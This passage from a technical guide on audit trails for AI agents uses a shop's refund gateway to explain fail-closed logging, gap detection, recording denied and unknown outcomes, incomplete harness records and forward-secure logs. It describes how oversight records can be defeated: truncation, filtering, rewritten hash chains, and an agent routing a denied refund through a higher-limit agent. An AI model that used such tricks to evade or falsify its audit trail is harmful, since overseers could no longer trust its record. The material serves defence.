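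Jing also found that the program that read the ledger silently skipped damaged lines. A report based on a damaged ledger therefore looks normal but is shorter than it should be. The program has to count the lines it can't parse and show that number next to the results.

### Refusing the action or losing the record

Linux and Kubernetes let their operators choose what happens when logging fails. HashiCorp's Vault, a store for passwords and keys like the one that holds the shop's emergency login, fails closed. HashiCorp's *Audit devices* gives the reason: ignoring audit failures would open an avenue for attack. (An audit device is a destination for Vault's log, such as a file or a network connection.)

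| System and setting | What it does when it can't record an event | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Linux, mode 0 | Skips the record and reports nothing | Silent gaps |
| Linux, mode 1, the default | Reports the problem in the system's general messages and continues | Gaps, with a notice in a different log |
| Linux, mode 2 | Stops the whole machine | Every service on the machine |
| Kubernetes, batch | Drops events when the buffer is full | Gaps under load |
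| Kubernetes, blocking | Holds each response while it processes the event, but doesn't reject the request if logging fails | Slower responses, and possible gaps |
| Kubernetes, blocking-strict | Rejects a request if logging fails on its arrival | Rejected requests for as long as the log is down |
| Vault | Answers no requests until an audit device can record them | Every service that needs a password or key from Vault |

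These settings protect less than their names suggest. Grubb (2013) told a user in *What constitutes -f failure?* that mode 2 in Linux covers only failures in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The audit daemon follows its own settings, so a machine in mode 2 may still keep running when its log disk is full. The kernel can also wait for space in the queue, by default for up to a minute, before it discards a record. This preserves records but slows programs.

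Strict mode in Kubernetes applies only to the log entry written when a request arrives. If logging fails after that, the server may already have carried out the request. Kubernetes' own sample policy turns off these arrival entries to avoid duplicates or save space, so strict mode does not protect an operator who copies that policy.

NIST lets each organisation decide what its systems do when logging fails. Its control AU-5, in the SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls, requires an organisation to alert named staff within a set time and to take further actions it has specified in advance. An optional addition calls for a full or partial shutdown, or a reduced service, unless there is another way to log. Published security baselines are more specific. Tenable's *CIS Debian Linux 11 v1.0.0 L2 Server* recommends strict settings for low disk space because detecting unauthorised access matters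 more than availability in high-security environments. ATO Pathways' *Configure auditd Disk Full Action when Disk Space Is Full* restricts the machine to administrators when the disk is full, but allows a different setting where availability matters more.

For refunds, failing closed is the better choice. A customer who waits an extra hour for €90 loses little, and the gateway can hold the request and pay once the log works again. An automated drug cabinet in a hospital should probably open anyway and save a local record, because a patient may need the drug immediately.

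If the shop fails closed, it can't pay refunds while the log store is down. A store that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost 9 hours a year. Adding a second store with the same availability and independent outages cuts this to about 32 seconds a year, if writing to either store is enough.

But a second store can also increase downtime. HashiCorp explains that Vault can continue with one working audit device if another returns an error. If a device hangs, so that a write never finishes, all requests wait until that device recovers, even if the others work. If either of the shop's two stores could hang and block every refund, downtime would rise to about 17.5 hours a year. The gateway should therefore limit each write to, say, two seconds, and try the other store if the write hasn't finished by then.

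The log store may have written an entry even if no confirmation arrives, since the reply may have got lost on its way back. The gateway should send the entry again under the same reference, and the log store should ignore any duplicate. The gateway can't refuse a refund that the bank has already paid, so if it can't write the outcome entry, it should keep the entry on its own disk, retry, and accept no new refunds until the entry is safe.

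The shop should test all this by disconnecting the log store in a test environment and requesting a refund. Jing's benchmark included 32 cases with deliberate faults, among them a ledger that the system could not write to. After a change to the software, one method of causing a fault silently stopped working, and the share of cases in which the system failed closed seemed to fall from 87.5% to 81.2%. Repairing the test brought it back to 87.5%. So the shop also has to confirm that the log was really unavailable during the test. (Even the higher figure means that one fault in eight did not make Jing's system refuse.)

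### When the log stops the service

If refunds stop when the log is full, a faulty program that repeats the same request all night could stop them, and so could an outsider who floods the shop with requests that it has to log. In tests by Sekar and colleagues, the Linux audit daemon produced 26 GB of records in three minutes of simulated mail-server work. At that rate, a 100 GB disk would fill in under 12 minutes.

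The fix is to keep any one source from using up the space the others need. Refund entries get their own disk space as well as their own queue, and each customer or program has a request limit. The log server needs limits too. The manual for the Linux audit daemon warns that allowing too many connections from one address can expose the server to a denial-of-service attack, and by default the daemon accepts only one per address.

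Staff also need a warning while they can still act. The Linux audit daemon has separate settings for low space, very low space and a full disk. Its developers have withdrawn the option to shut down the machine at the first stage, because administrators can't free up space on a machine that is off. HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* describes a similar problem in Vault. When the log disk is full, adding another audit device can't help, since Vault would have to serve a request to add it, so someone has to free up space on the disk. HashiCorp's support article *Blocked Audit Logging* confirms that there is no workaround.

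A log can slow a service long before the disk is full. Jing's gate searched its ledger to check earlier approvals, and finding the oldest record among 50,000 lines took 676 milliseconds. A better search method cut this to 228 milliseconds and made recent records almost instant to find, but lookups of very old approvals became about 30% slower in a long mixed test. Jing thinks someone could use these lookups to slow the system on purpose. Even a small shop could have this problem, since a few hundred decisions a day would produce 50,000 lines within a month or two. An index, or a new file each month, would keep the searches short.

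Failing open has its own security problem. Gaps in the log appear when the system is busiest, and Sekar and colleagues warn that attackers may time their actions for such periods or create the load themselves. A shop that fails open to stay available should at least limit the total it will refund without a record.

### Microsoft's missing logs

In September 2024 Microsoft lost some of its cloud customers' security logs, while the services themselves kept running. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* quotes the company's preliminary review. From about 23:00 UTC on 2 September, some of Microsoft's internal monitoring agents (small log-collection programs, not AI agents) failed to upload log data properly. A fix for another problem in Microsoft's log collection service had triggered a bug in the agents.

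The affected products included Entra, which manages logins, and Sentinel, which searches logs for signs of an attack. A tool like Sentinel can't raise an alarm about a login that is missing from its data, so a customer could easily have mistaken the missing logs for a month without suspicious activity.

According to Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services*, Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September and began periodically restarting the agents or their servers. This made the logs more complete, though some entries arrived late. John Sheehan, a Microsoft vice president, later told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had solved the problem by rolling back a service change and informed all affected customers. The restarts and the rollback limited further losses, but customers still had to reassess their records, as they did after the Copilot fault.

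Conflicting dates made it harder for customers to search for intruders during the gap in the logs. The customer notice seen by Business Insider gave 2 to 19 September, Techzine puts the repair on 30 September, and SC Media's *Microsoft customer security logs misplaced due to vulnerability* puts the end of the disruption in early October. Different services may have recovered at different times. Customers needed the exact hours for each service, ideally in the log itself.

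### Making a loss visible

The simplest way to reveal a missing entry is to number the entries. The gateway has to assign the number when it creates the entry, before buffering it. If the log store has entries 8101 and 8104 with nothing between them, two are missing. If the log store assigned the numbers on arrival, those two entries would be numbered 8101 and 8102, and nobody would notice the gap. A hash chain that starts after the buffer wouldn't reveal the gap either.

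A gap in the numbering is visible only when a later entry arrives. If the gateway loses its connection after entry 8104, the log ends there, as it would on an evening without refunds. To make the failure detectable, the gateway sends a heartbeat every minute, even if there is nothing else to report. This is a short entry with the time and the last number used. The log store raises an alarm if two heartbeats in a row fail to arrive. The Linux audit daemon can check for clients that have gone silent, but does not do so by default.

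Heartbeats must take the same route as ordinary entries, because a collection program that can't upload its data may still report over another connection that it is running. If each heartbeat includes the last entry's sequence number, the log store can also detect when heartbeats arrive but ordinary entries don't.

Once the connection is back, the gateway should write a gap entry, such as "entries 8102 to 8103 lost, 10:02:10 to 10:02:14, buffer full". It needs a little reserved space for this entry, or the entry will be lost too when the buffer is full. Linux and Kubernetes offer something cruder, a counter of lost events. The counter doesn't show when the events occurred, and an administrator can reset the one in Linux.

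The messages that should accompany the counter can also fail to appear. In *Lost events during boot*, a post on the Linux-audit mailing list, a user reported that the counter showed 73 lost events after a restart, although the queue had room for 8,192 and the log contained only 644. Linux was in mode 1 and should have reported the loss in its general messages, but the user found no such report. An alarm that reads the counter directly would have detected the loss.

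None of these methods can recover what a missing entry contained. Two missing numbers might stand for a €900 refund or for two harmless heartbeats. A gap entry that attributes the loss to a full buffer is only as reliable as the gateway that wrote it, and someone who controls the gateway could also renumber the entries to hide a gap. Events that never received a number, such as refunds that bypassed the gateway or events of a type that somebody switched off, leave no gap.

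If the gateway restarts its numbering at 1 after a crash, a reader can't tell whether the last entries before the crash are missing. The gateway should save each number to disk before using it, or start each run with a new identifier and record where the previous run ended. Two gateways should each keep their own series, because sharing one would require them to coordinate every number.

When the exact times of a gap are known, the accountant has only a short period to check. The entries lost between 10:02:10 and 10:02:14 may include refunds, so the accountant asks the bank for every payment made in those four seconds and just before and after, then adds any missing refund to the log as a late entry.

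## Recording denied, failed and unfinished actions

Sequence numbers can reveal a lost entry only if the system tried to write one, and many systems log only the actions that succeed. In the shop, such a log would contain the €90 refund (R-5072) but not the agent's earlier request for €900 (R-5071), which the gateway refused.

### How an attempt can end

| What happened to the attempt | Example | What several in a row may reveal |
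|---|---|---|
| Denied: a rule refused it | The gateway refuses to refund €900 for €90 headphones | Someone testing the limits, a faulty rule, or an agent that will try another route |
| Failed: the gateway approved it, but it didn't work | The bank rejects the refund because the customer's account is closed | Outdated customer data, or a fault at the bank |
| Abandoned: someone stopped it before it reached the bank | The customer withdraws the request while it waits in a queue | A queue that is too slow, or an approver who never answers |
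| Unknown: the gateway sent it and received no reply | The connection breaks just after the gateway contacts the bank | Refunds that the shop may pay twice |

Denials need the most interpretation. Suppose the gateway denies 50 refund requests in a day. Thirty-one come from different customers in the hour after the shop installs version 15 of its rules, and each is for exactly the price of the item. The likely cause is a faulty rule, such as one that compares the refund with the price before tax. Another 12 come from one conversation and are for €95, €100, €110 and so on for the same €90 headphones, so someone is probably looking for the limit. The last seven are slips such as an extra zero. An investigator can separate these groups only if each entry contains the customer, the order, the amount, and the rule that blocked the request, with its version.

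A denial can also make a later payment look suspicious. Suppose the gateway blocks a €400 refund because the refund agent's limit is €200. Two minutes later, a payments agent with a limit of €1,000 refunds €400 on the same order. This refund looks routine on its own, but alongside the denial it looks like a way around the €200 limit.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format for agents, lists nine machine-readable reasons for a denial, including a missing permission, a revoked agent identity and a repeated request. With fixed codes, a program can count denials by cause, which is hard to do with free text.

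### One attempt, one outcome

The gateway gives every attempt an identifier, and every attempt ends with exactly one outcome. At the end of the day the numbers have to add up:

attempts = completed + denied + failed + unknown

1,000 = 930 + 50 + 15 + 5

Abandoned refunds count as failed because no money moved, but they are recorded with a separate reason. Of the 15 failed refunds here, the bank rejected 11, and customers withdrew the other four after the gateway had approved them but before it contacted the bank. If a customer withdraws a request after the gateway has sent it, the outcome is unknown until the bank responds.

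Under this rule, the gateway must also write an entry when a request arrives, before it checks any rules. So far it has assigned a reference on arrival but written its first entry only after approving the refund. Without the arrival entry, a crash during the check, or a check that someone has programmed to discard certain requests, would leave no record of the request.

The audit trail also needs a rule for what counts as a new attempt. If the agent changes the amount from €900 to €90, the gateway has to decide again, so the corrected request gets a new identifier and a link to the old one. If the gateway resends the same instruction to the bank because a connection broke, the identifier stays the same.

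Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, proposes almost the same equation for AI systems that generate text or images. (SCITT is a framework for registering signed statements in a log that outsiders can check.) Every recorded attempt must have exactly one outcome, either a refusal, a generated result or an error. If an attempt has no outcome, the request is still in progress or the logging was incomplete. An outcome with no recorded attempt means someone invented it or the logging failed. Two outcomes for one attempt mean the data is damaged.

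To find these faults, the check has to go through the identifiers one by one, because the totals can match anyway. If one refund has two outcomes and another has none, the shop still counts 1,000 attempts and 1,000 outcomes. Even checking each identifier can't reveal an attempt that somebody deleted together with its outcome, because the remaining 999 attempts still match 999 outcomes (929 + 50 + 15 + 5). Kamimura acknowledges this limit and proposes a commitment to the whole set of entries, such as a checkpoint that an outsider holds.

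Using one label for two different things can also make the count wrong. In Sharif's format, an action that moves money in a high-risk system needs one entry before it and another after it. "Success" in the earlier entry means only that the system authorised the action. On the shop's day, 950 refunds are labelled "success" before the payment (930 + 15 + 5) and 930 after it, so a program that counts every "success" would report 1,880 successful refunds. To prevent this, the program can count only the later entries, or the shop can label the earlier ones "approved" instead.

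### What the 930 leave out

If the shop logs only the 930 completed refunds, the external accountant will find that every refund in the log followed the rules and succeeded.

She can't tell whether the gateway enforces anything. On a day when nobody asks for too much, it would log the same permitted refunds even if its checks were switched off. Evidence that a rule works has to include requests it blocked. The log also omits the 31 customers with legitimate claims, so it can't support their complaints, and the faulty rule may stay in force for weeks.

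Kamimura makes a similar argument about image generators. He writes that in January 2026 the AI system Grok generated millions of harmful images while its provider maintained that its moderation systems were working, and outsiders could not verify whether it had refused any requests. A refusal log would have given them figures to test. It would not have shown that the refusals were right. Kamimura claims only that a log entry establishes that a system reported a refusal, and when.

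The five refunds with unknown outcomes matter for a different reason. If the bank paid three of them, its statement for the day lists 933 refunds, and the shop's log has no record of an attempt for three of those payments.

### Finding out what happened to the other five

After a timeout, the gateway can record how long it waited but not whether the action succeeded. Sharif's format has "timeout" as an outcome, but for a payment it is better to record "unknown" as the outcome and the timeout as the reason. Otherwise a reader may take the timeout for a failure and send the money again.

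If each of the five refunds is for €90 and the bank has paid three, sending all five again under new references pays three customers twice and costs the shop an extra €270. If the shop instead assumes that all five went through, two customers are each left without their €90.

The safer procedure uses the reference that the gateway attached to each refund:

1. The gateway asks the bank for the status of the reference.
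2. If the bank has paid or rejected the refund, the gateway records that result with the bank's own reference.
3. If the bank doesn't recognise the reference, the gateway waits until the bank's processing limit has passed, because the instruction may still be in a queue.
4. The gateway then sends the refund again under the same reference, provided that the bank treats a repeated reference as the same payment. Engineers call this property idempotency, and many payment services offer it.

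If the bank offers no such guarantee, a person should settle the case before any money moves again.

Whatever the answer, the gateway leaves the old entry unchanged and adds a new one with the reference, the outcome that replaces "unknown", the source of the answer and the time. Unknown is the only outcome that a later entry may replace. Suppose the bank confirms three payments but never received the other two instructions. The shop doesn't send those two refunds again because the customers have since accepted vouchers. The corrected count for the day is 1,000 = 933 + 50 + 17 + 0. The original count remains in the log, so the accountant can see that the shop didn't know about three payments on the evening it closed its books.

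An unknown outcome also needs an owner and a deadline. Without them, people can leave awkward cases in that category indefinitely. The daily report should include the age of the oldest unknown refund, because "5 unknown" looks the same whether the refunds are new each day or have been there for a month.

### Tool calls that SWE-agent refused and did not save

The equation works only if the count starts early enough. The coding harness SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn, and on 19 of 28 runs its saved records omitted both the refused calls and the refusals. In one run Dai and colleagues describe, the model put three calls in one reply. The harness refused the reply and asked for a single call, which the model then sent. A separate log of the traffic between harness and model held four messages from this exchange, but SWE-agent's saved record held only the last two.

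SWE-agent does the same with a call that has an argument it doesn't accept. Each entry it did save was true, and each record looked complete. The researchers found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would mislead a reader, and nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent. A reader who has only the record can't tell whether it is one of them.

In the shop, a model might put refunds for three customers in one reply. The harness rejects the reply, and the model resends only the first refund, so the other two customers receive nothing. The gateway's equation still balances because those two refunds never reached the gateway.

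The fix is to write an entry as soon as the model's reply arrives, before the harness parses it. Each call in the reply gets an identifier, and refused calls get the outcome "denied" with the reason, such as "more than one call per turn". The harness's counts can then also be checked against the gateway's. If the model made 1,012 refund calls and the harness refused 12, the gateway should have 1,000 attempts.

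Kamimura also requires an attempt entry before any safety check begins. In the current version of his draft, he claims only that this makes selective logging detectable among registered attempts. In an earlier version, he claimed that it prevents selective logging. The current claim is more accurate, because a harness can still skip the entry, and the attempt then can't be counted.

### Two services that left out failures

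Secureworks' *Undetected Azure Active Directory Brute-Force Attacks* (2021) describes a gap in the sign-in log of Microsoft's cloud login service. The service has a feature that signs people in automatically when they use a company computer, and part of this feature could also check a username and password. The researchers found that successful checks appeared in the customer's sign-in log, but failed ones did not.

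This gap kept customers' tools from detecting password guessing, because those tools looked for sign-in events. Many wrong passwords followed by a right one suggest a break-in, but if the failures aren't recorded, the same sequence looks like an ordinary login.

Secureworks reported the problem on 29 June 2021. On 21 July Microsoft confirmed the behaviour but called it "by design". Secureworks published its analysis on 29 September, and Microsoft then replied that it was adding logging for every step, including successful, failed and abandoned attempts. Secureworks later verified that successful and failed attempts appeared in the log. Microsoft also pointed out that an automatic lockout already protected this part of the service. That reduces the danger, but a company still wants to know when someone is guessing its employees' passwords.

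Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a similar gap in logging blocked requests. An AWS customer can connect its own network to an AWS service through a private connection called a VPC endpoint, and can attach a policy that blocks outside accounts. When AWS announced the fix, it acknowledged that there had been "no built-in mechanism to log denied actions". Customers who wanted to see blocked requests often had to build their own tools to inspect encrypted traffic.

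On 14 February 2025, AWS released a fix that adds a new type of log entry for traffic through these connections, at first for five services (AWS, 2025). Customers can log everything or only the denials. The fix is weaker than Microsoft's in one respect, because the entries are off by default and cost extra (AWS, *Logging network activity events*), so customers who don't know about them still have the old gap.

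### What laws, standards and drafts require

Few rules deal with denied and failed actions in any detail, and the most detailed texts have the least authority.

| Rule | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Automatic event logs for high-risk systems, and at least six months' storage |
| EU directive MiFID II, Article 17 | Law; in force | High-frequency trading firms must store all orders they place, including cancelled ones |
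| PCI DSS 10.2 | Industry standard; binding through contracts | Entries for failed access attempts, and a success or failure mark on every event |
| NIST SP 800-53, AU-2 and AU-3 | Control catalogue; mandatory for US federal systems | The organisation chooses which events to log, and each entry must include the outcome |
| AIMS | Working-group draft | The requested action and the decision to allow or refuse it |
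| Kamimura's draft | Individual draft | One outcome for each request to generate content |
| Sharif's draft | Individual draft | One of five outcomes in each entry, with optional reasons for a denial |

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". It lists purposes for the logs, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system in use, but doesn't specifically mention refused or failed actions. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 puts a similar duty on the organisation that uses the system. Other EU or national law may set a different period.

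These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by the product laws in Annex I, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields in Annex III. An agent that refunds headphones probably falls outside all of them, so Article 12 is unlikely to bind the shop.

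Even a log that meets Article 12 may not settle a dispute. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that a log containing only actions, times and decisions to permit them may satisfy part of the recording duty but can't show, for example, whether a person had the authority and the time to intervene. To show that, an entry must identify the legal category of the event and its relation to other events. In the shop, "10:02, €900, permitted" doesn't show whether the agent's permission was still valid at 10:02. The argument is sound for the cases he works through. Janssen has planned an experiment in which panels of experts try to answer such questions from different kinds of log, but he has not reported results.

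The trading rule is relevant to agent designers because a cancelled order is an abandoned action. A regulator who suspects that a firm placed orders only to mislead other traders, and then cancelled them, would find no record of those orders in a log of completed trades.

Shops that handle card payments agree by contract to follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, so it may matter more to this shop than the AI Act. The NIST controls give organisations more freedom. AU-2 lets them choose which events to log but requires them to explain why that choice is adequate for later investigations. AU-3 lists what each entry must contain, including the outcome and the identities involved.

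The AIMS draft began as *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), which described how agents should prove their identity and obtain permission. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has since adopted it. The July 2026 text (Kasselman and colleagues) requires a tamper-evident record of each authorisation decision. The record's minimum fields include the agent, the person it acts for, the tool, the requested action, the decision and an identifier that links related entries.

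The list has no field for the result of the action. A log with only these fields would show 950 approved refunds and 50 denied ones for the shop's day, without distinguishing the failed and unknown refunds from the approved ones that went through. Zhao found that the minimum fields in the working group's version also omit the arguments that determine an action's effect. In the shop's log, the refund amount would be missing, so the agent's extra zero would not appear.

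Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, and the IETF doesn't endorse a draft by publishing it. Kamimura's draft covers refused requests for content, and he points to a separate individual draft by Sabey (2026) for refusals by agents. Zhao adds that even the word "MUST" in an IETF draft creates no legal duty.

Sharif's draft shows why a buyer shouldn't treat a supplier's list of matching standards as proof of compliance. It is dated 19 August 2026, more than three weeks after the amendment took effect, but still gives August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's logging duty. It also matches its fields to ISO/IEC 24970, which it describes as a standard for the life cycle of AI systems, although that project concerns their logging. And it cites prEN 18229-1 as a European transparency standard, although "pr" marks a draft. Under the AI Act, companies that follow a European standard are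 presumed to comply only once the EU has published a reference to the finished standard in its Official Journal.

### The case against logging every attempt

Volume is a weak reason to log only completed refunds. If the shop keeps all 1,000 attempts instead of the 930 completed ones, it stores records of about 7.5% more refunds. Volume matters more for network traffic or page views, where refused requests may far outnumber useful ones. AWS's option to log only denials is a reasonable compromise there, although a log without the successes can't show what share of requests the policy blocked. Janssen also predicts that more logging brings diminishing benefits if the entries lack the categories and relations an investigator needs, which is a reason to improve the entries before adding more.

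Someone can also flood the log on purpose. If a program sends a million excessive refund requests in a night, the day's count becomes 1,001,000 = 930 + 1,000,050 + 15 + 5, and the 12 requests from the customer who was testing the limit are almost impossible to notice. A limit on requests per customer helps, and so do summaries. For example, after refusing one customer 20 times for the same reason, the gateway can write one entry a minute with the number of refusals, the highest amount and the first and last identifiers. The number of identifiers in that range without their own entry must equal the number of refusals in the summary, so the equation still works. The shop loses the exact amounts of the summarised requests. The gateway should never summarise completed or unknown refunds, because each may have moved money.

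The strongest objection to recording refused requests is that they may contain personal data. A customer may explain that she returned the headphones because of an illness, or paste card details into the chat. If the shop refuses the refund, it has even less reason to keep such details than if it had paid. Refused requests can also contain working credentials. Kasselman and colleagues repeat existing advice to log an identifier or a hash of an access token instead of the token itself.

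Both individual drafts rely on hashes to protect such data. Kamimura's draft forbids storing the original prompt, and Sharif's forbids storing an action's raw input and output. The log then contains only hashes of this data, which someone who already has the text can use to confirm that it matches.

Hashing works badly for short, predictable data. If the shop hashes an order number together with an amount, anyone who knows the order number can try all 100,000 possible amounts between one cent and €1,000 in well under a second. Kamimura lists such dictionary attacks among the risks of his own design. The hash therefore gives little protection, yet an accountant has to run the same search to find out whether the agent requested €90 or €900. Adding a secret key to the hash stops outsiders from guessing, but the amount of a refund belongs in the log in plain figures anyway.

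It is better to store the facts of the attempt separately from the conversation around it. The log entry contains the order number, the amount, a pseudonym for the customer, the outcome, the reason code and a reference to the customer's message. The message itself goes into a different data store with tighter access and an early deletion date. The shop can delete it without breaking the hash chain, because the message was never part of the chain. Sharif recommends a similar separation for organisations that need the raw data for debugging.

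Deletion is harder once personal data is in the chain. Sharif proposes replacing the entry with a "tombstone", which keeps the original identifier, time and hash but removes the content. The next entry still refers to the original's hash, so a program checking the chain has to look up the hash stored in the tombstone to accept the mismatch. The tombstone shows that an entry was removed, but it gives an administrator a pretext for removing the record of a €900 refund. The shop should therefore require a second person to approve each tombstone and keep the amount and outcome in it, since neither reveals anything about the customer's illness.

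## The administrator who controls the log

An administrator who can edit the log directly can remove an entry without leaving a tombstone. A single gateway, numbered entries and exactly one outcome per attempt protect well against crashes and oversights, but they all depend on software that somebody configures, and in a small shop the same person usually looks after the log. Suppose this administrator wrote the rule that let the agent's €900 refund through and doesn't want anyone to find out.

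### Six powers over a trail

| Power | What the administrator might do | Defence | What the defence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the log | Switch off logging for ten minutes | Heartbeats that an outsider receives; a gateway that fails closed | What happened in the gap |
| Narrow it | Exclude refunds above €500 | A record of every settings change, stored elsewhere; regular test refunds | Refunds paid before anyone noticed the filter |
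| Edit an entry | Change €900 to €90 | A hash chain whose latest fingerprint an outsider holds | Entries newer than the outsider's copy |
| Cut off the end | Delete everything after 10:01 | An outside copy of the entry count and the latest fingerprint | Entries newer than that copy |
| Rebuild the log | Edit an entry and recompute every later fingerprint | The same outside copy, or keys that the log has already erased | The original text, unless somebody copied that too |
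| Write false entries | Make the gateway pay €900 and log €90 | Comparison with the bank's statement | Errors that also reached the bank |

The first two powers take effect before an entry exists, so cryptography on the stored log can't protect against them. A filter is harder to notice than a stopped log because the heartbeats continue, and the excluded refunds may never get a number, which would leave no gap in the sequence. The only trace is then the settings change, so the gateway should send an entry about it to a store outside the administrator's control and wait for confirmation before applying the new setting. Datadog found this kind of entry missing when it tested Copilot Studio.

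Protecting the stored log doesn't help against false entries either. Most of the defences below deal with the other three powers, which change or remove existing entries.

*BioFirewall* (2026) describes a system that screens AI-designed genetic sequences for dangerous ones, and reports that the system's hash chain detects accidents and tampering by people without special privileges, but not a rewrite by an administrator. The software has a connection for sending the latest fingerprint to a second party, but no second party is set up to receive it.

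### Erasing the key after every entry

Anyone can recompute a plain hash chain because it contains no secret. A keyed chain uses a secret key to give each entry a tag, a short code that only someone with the key can produce or check. The usual method is HMAC, which combines the key with a hash function. An administrator without the key can't write a valid tag for an altered entry.

But the logging program needs the key to tag the next entry, so the key is in the machine's memory, where an administrator with full privileges can read it. He can then produce a valid tag for any entry, old or new.

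Forward-secure logging limits the damage by destroying old keys. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed it for audit logs in a 1997 technical report and developed the theory in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001). The best-known design dates from 1998. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, consider a machine that keeps a log but that an attacker may one day take over, such as an electronic wallet that only occasionally contacts a bank. (A journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), followed a year later.) The log works like this:

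1. Before the first entry, the logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere agree on a starting key.
2. For each new entry, the logging machine computes the next fingerprint in the hash chain.
3. It computes a tag for that fingerprint with the current key, and stores both with the entry.
4. It derives the next key from the current one with a one-way function, which is easy to compute forwards but which nobody can practically reverse.
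5. It overwrites the old key so that no copy remains.

The three refunds in the earlier toy chain had the fingerprints 47, 377 and 766. We can add keys by starting with 123 and making each new key the remainder when the square of the previous key is divided by 997. Each tag is the remainder when the key times the fingerprint is divided by 997.

| Entry | Fingerprint | Key used | Tag stored | Key left in memory |
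|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: €40 | 47 | 123 | 796 | 174 |
| 2: €900 | 377 | 174 | 793 | 366 |
| 3: €25 | 766 | 366 | 199 | 358 |

The administrator takes over the machine after the third entry and finds only the key 358. He changes €900 to €90, which changes the fingerprint of entry 2 to 564. The matching tag is 174 × 564 = 98,136, remainder 430, but he no longer has the key 174. If he uses 358 instead, he gets 518. The accountant, who has the starting key, squares 123, gets 174, expects the tag 430 and sees the forgery. (With numbers this small the administrator could find the old keys in seconds, and dividing a tag by its fingerprint would give the key away at once. HMAC with a 256-bit key has neither weakness.)

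The administrator can still use key 358 to tag entry 4 and to derive the key for every later entry. If the gateway pays €1,500 tomorrow, he can log it as €15 with a valid tag. Schneier and Kelsey say no security measure can prevent this, because an attacker who controls a machine can make it write anything.

The protection therefore covers only entries made before the takeover, and for an administrator that moment is hard to define. An intruder arrives at some point and finds the earlier keys gone, but an administrator who installed the system could have copied the starting key on the first day, leaving no entry safe from him. Even one who became dishonest last week may have an old backup, or a saved image of the machine's memory, that contains last month's key. Schneier and Kelsey require the machine to delete each key irretrievably, which is hard to guarantee on a modern server that somebody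 else backs up every night. For the shop, the accountant or another outsider should set up the starting key, and the gateway should keep the current key where backups don't copy it.

An attacker can also alter the last entry before a takeover if he gets in after the machine writes that entry but before it replaces the key. Similarly, an administrator can change an entry while it waits in a memory buffer for its tag, so the program should compute the tag before it queues the entry.

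Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each entry with a key derived from the current tag key and the entry's type. The trusted machine can give a reader the keys to only some types of entry, and the reader can't use those keys to alter anything. In the shop, the accountant could read every refund entry without seeing entries about customers' messages.

Schneier and Kelsey say that their method adds little when a reliable connection to a trusted machine is always available, because the logging machine can simply send each entry there. Their erased keys are meant to protect entries between contacts, and the operator can adjust that interval. If an operator expects a break-in as often as once a minute, the machine should send its entries at least that often. The refund gateway is online all day, so it should rely first on copying, and use erased keys to protect any entries it has not yet sent. Both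 are easy to try with syslog-ng, a widely used logging program whose *secure-logging* manual describes a module that adds forward integrity.

### Cutting off the end

The administrator can delete entries 2 and 3, which is easier than forging the tag of entry 2. The log then holds one refund of €40, with its genuine fingerprint 47 and genuine tag 796. As *BioFirewall* explains, the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a verifier can't distinguish a shortened log from one that never had more entries.

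Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008) called this a truncation attack and showed that the designs of Bellare and Yee and of Schneier and Kelsey were vulnerable to it. Truncation is the attack to expect, because someone who has just broken in wants to remove the entries that show how he got in, and those are the most recent ones, at the end of the log.

Schneier and Kelsey did foresee deletion. The trusted machine has a record that the log exists, so an attacker can't delete the whole log and claim it never started. When the logging machine closes a log properly, it writes a final entry and destroys the last key, so nobody can later shorten the log and forge a new ending. Schneier and Kelsey claim that the trusted machine will detect missing entries at the next contact. Ma and Tsudik object that it can do so only if it can determine how many entries there should be. That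 would be possible if the log gained one entry every minute, but refunds arrive at irregular times.

Ma and Tsudik found a second problem, delayed detection, in how the older design checks a log. A reader who wants to verify the log before the trusted machine has a full copy sends that machine only the last fingerprint and tag. In the toy log, the administrator changes entry 2 to €90, recomputes the fingerprints of entries 2 and 3 as 564 and 581, and leaves their old tags unchanged. Then he adds a harmless fourth refund of €60. Its fingerprint is 153, the remainder from 31 × 581 + 28 + 60 = 18,099, and with the key 358 he computes a correct tag of 936. The check on entry 4 succeeds, although the tags on entries 2 and 3 are wrong. The shop's verifier should check every tag each time, which takes longer but would reveal the change.

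One remedy for truncation is to merge all the tags into one. The program adds each new tag to a running total, then erases the individual tag. To shorten the log undetected, an attacker would have to remove the deleted entries' tags from the total, and he doesn't have them. This works against an intruder who arrives late and finds only the current total, though a reader who wants to check a single refund has to verify the whole log. But an administrator with last night's backup can restore the log, the total and the key together, which removes today's entries without creating any inconsistency.

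Someone outside has to keep a record of the number of entries and the latest fingerprint. The accountant would write "3 entries, 766" on her slip of paper. If the log later has two entries, she knows one is missing. If it has 50, she checks that the fingerprint of entry 3 is still 766. The count alone would not be enough, because the administrator could delete the €900 refund and add a harmless entry in its place.

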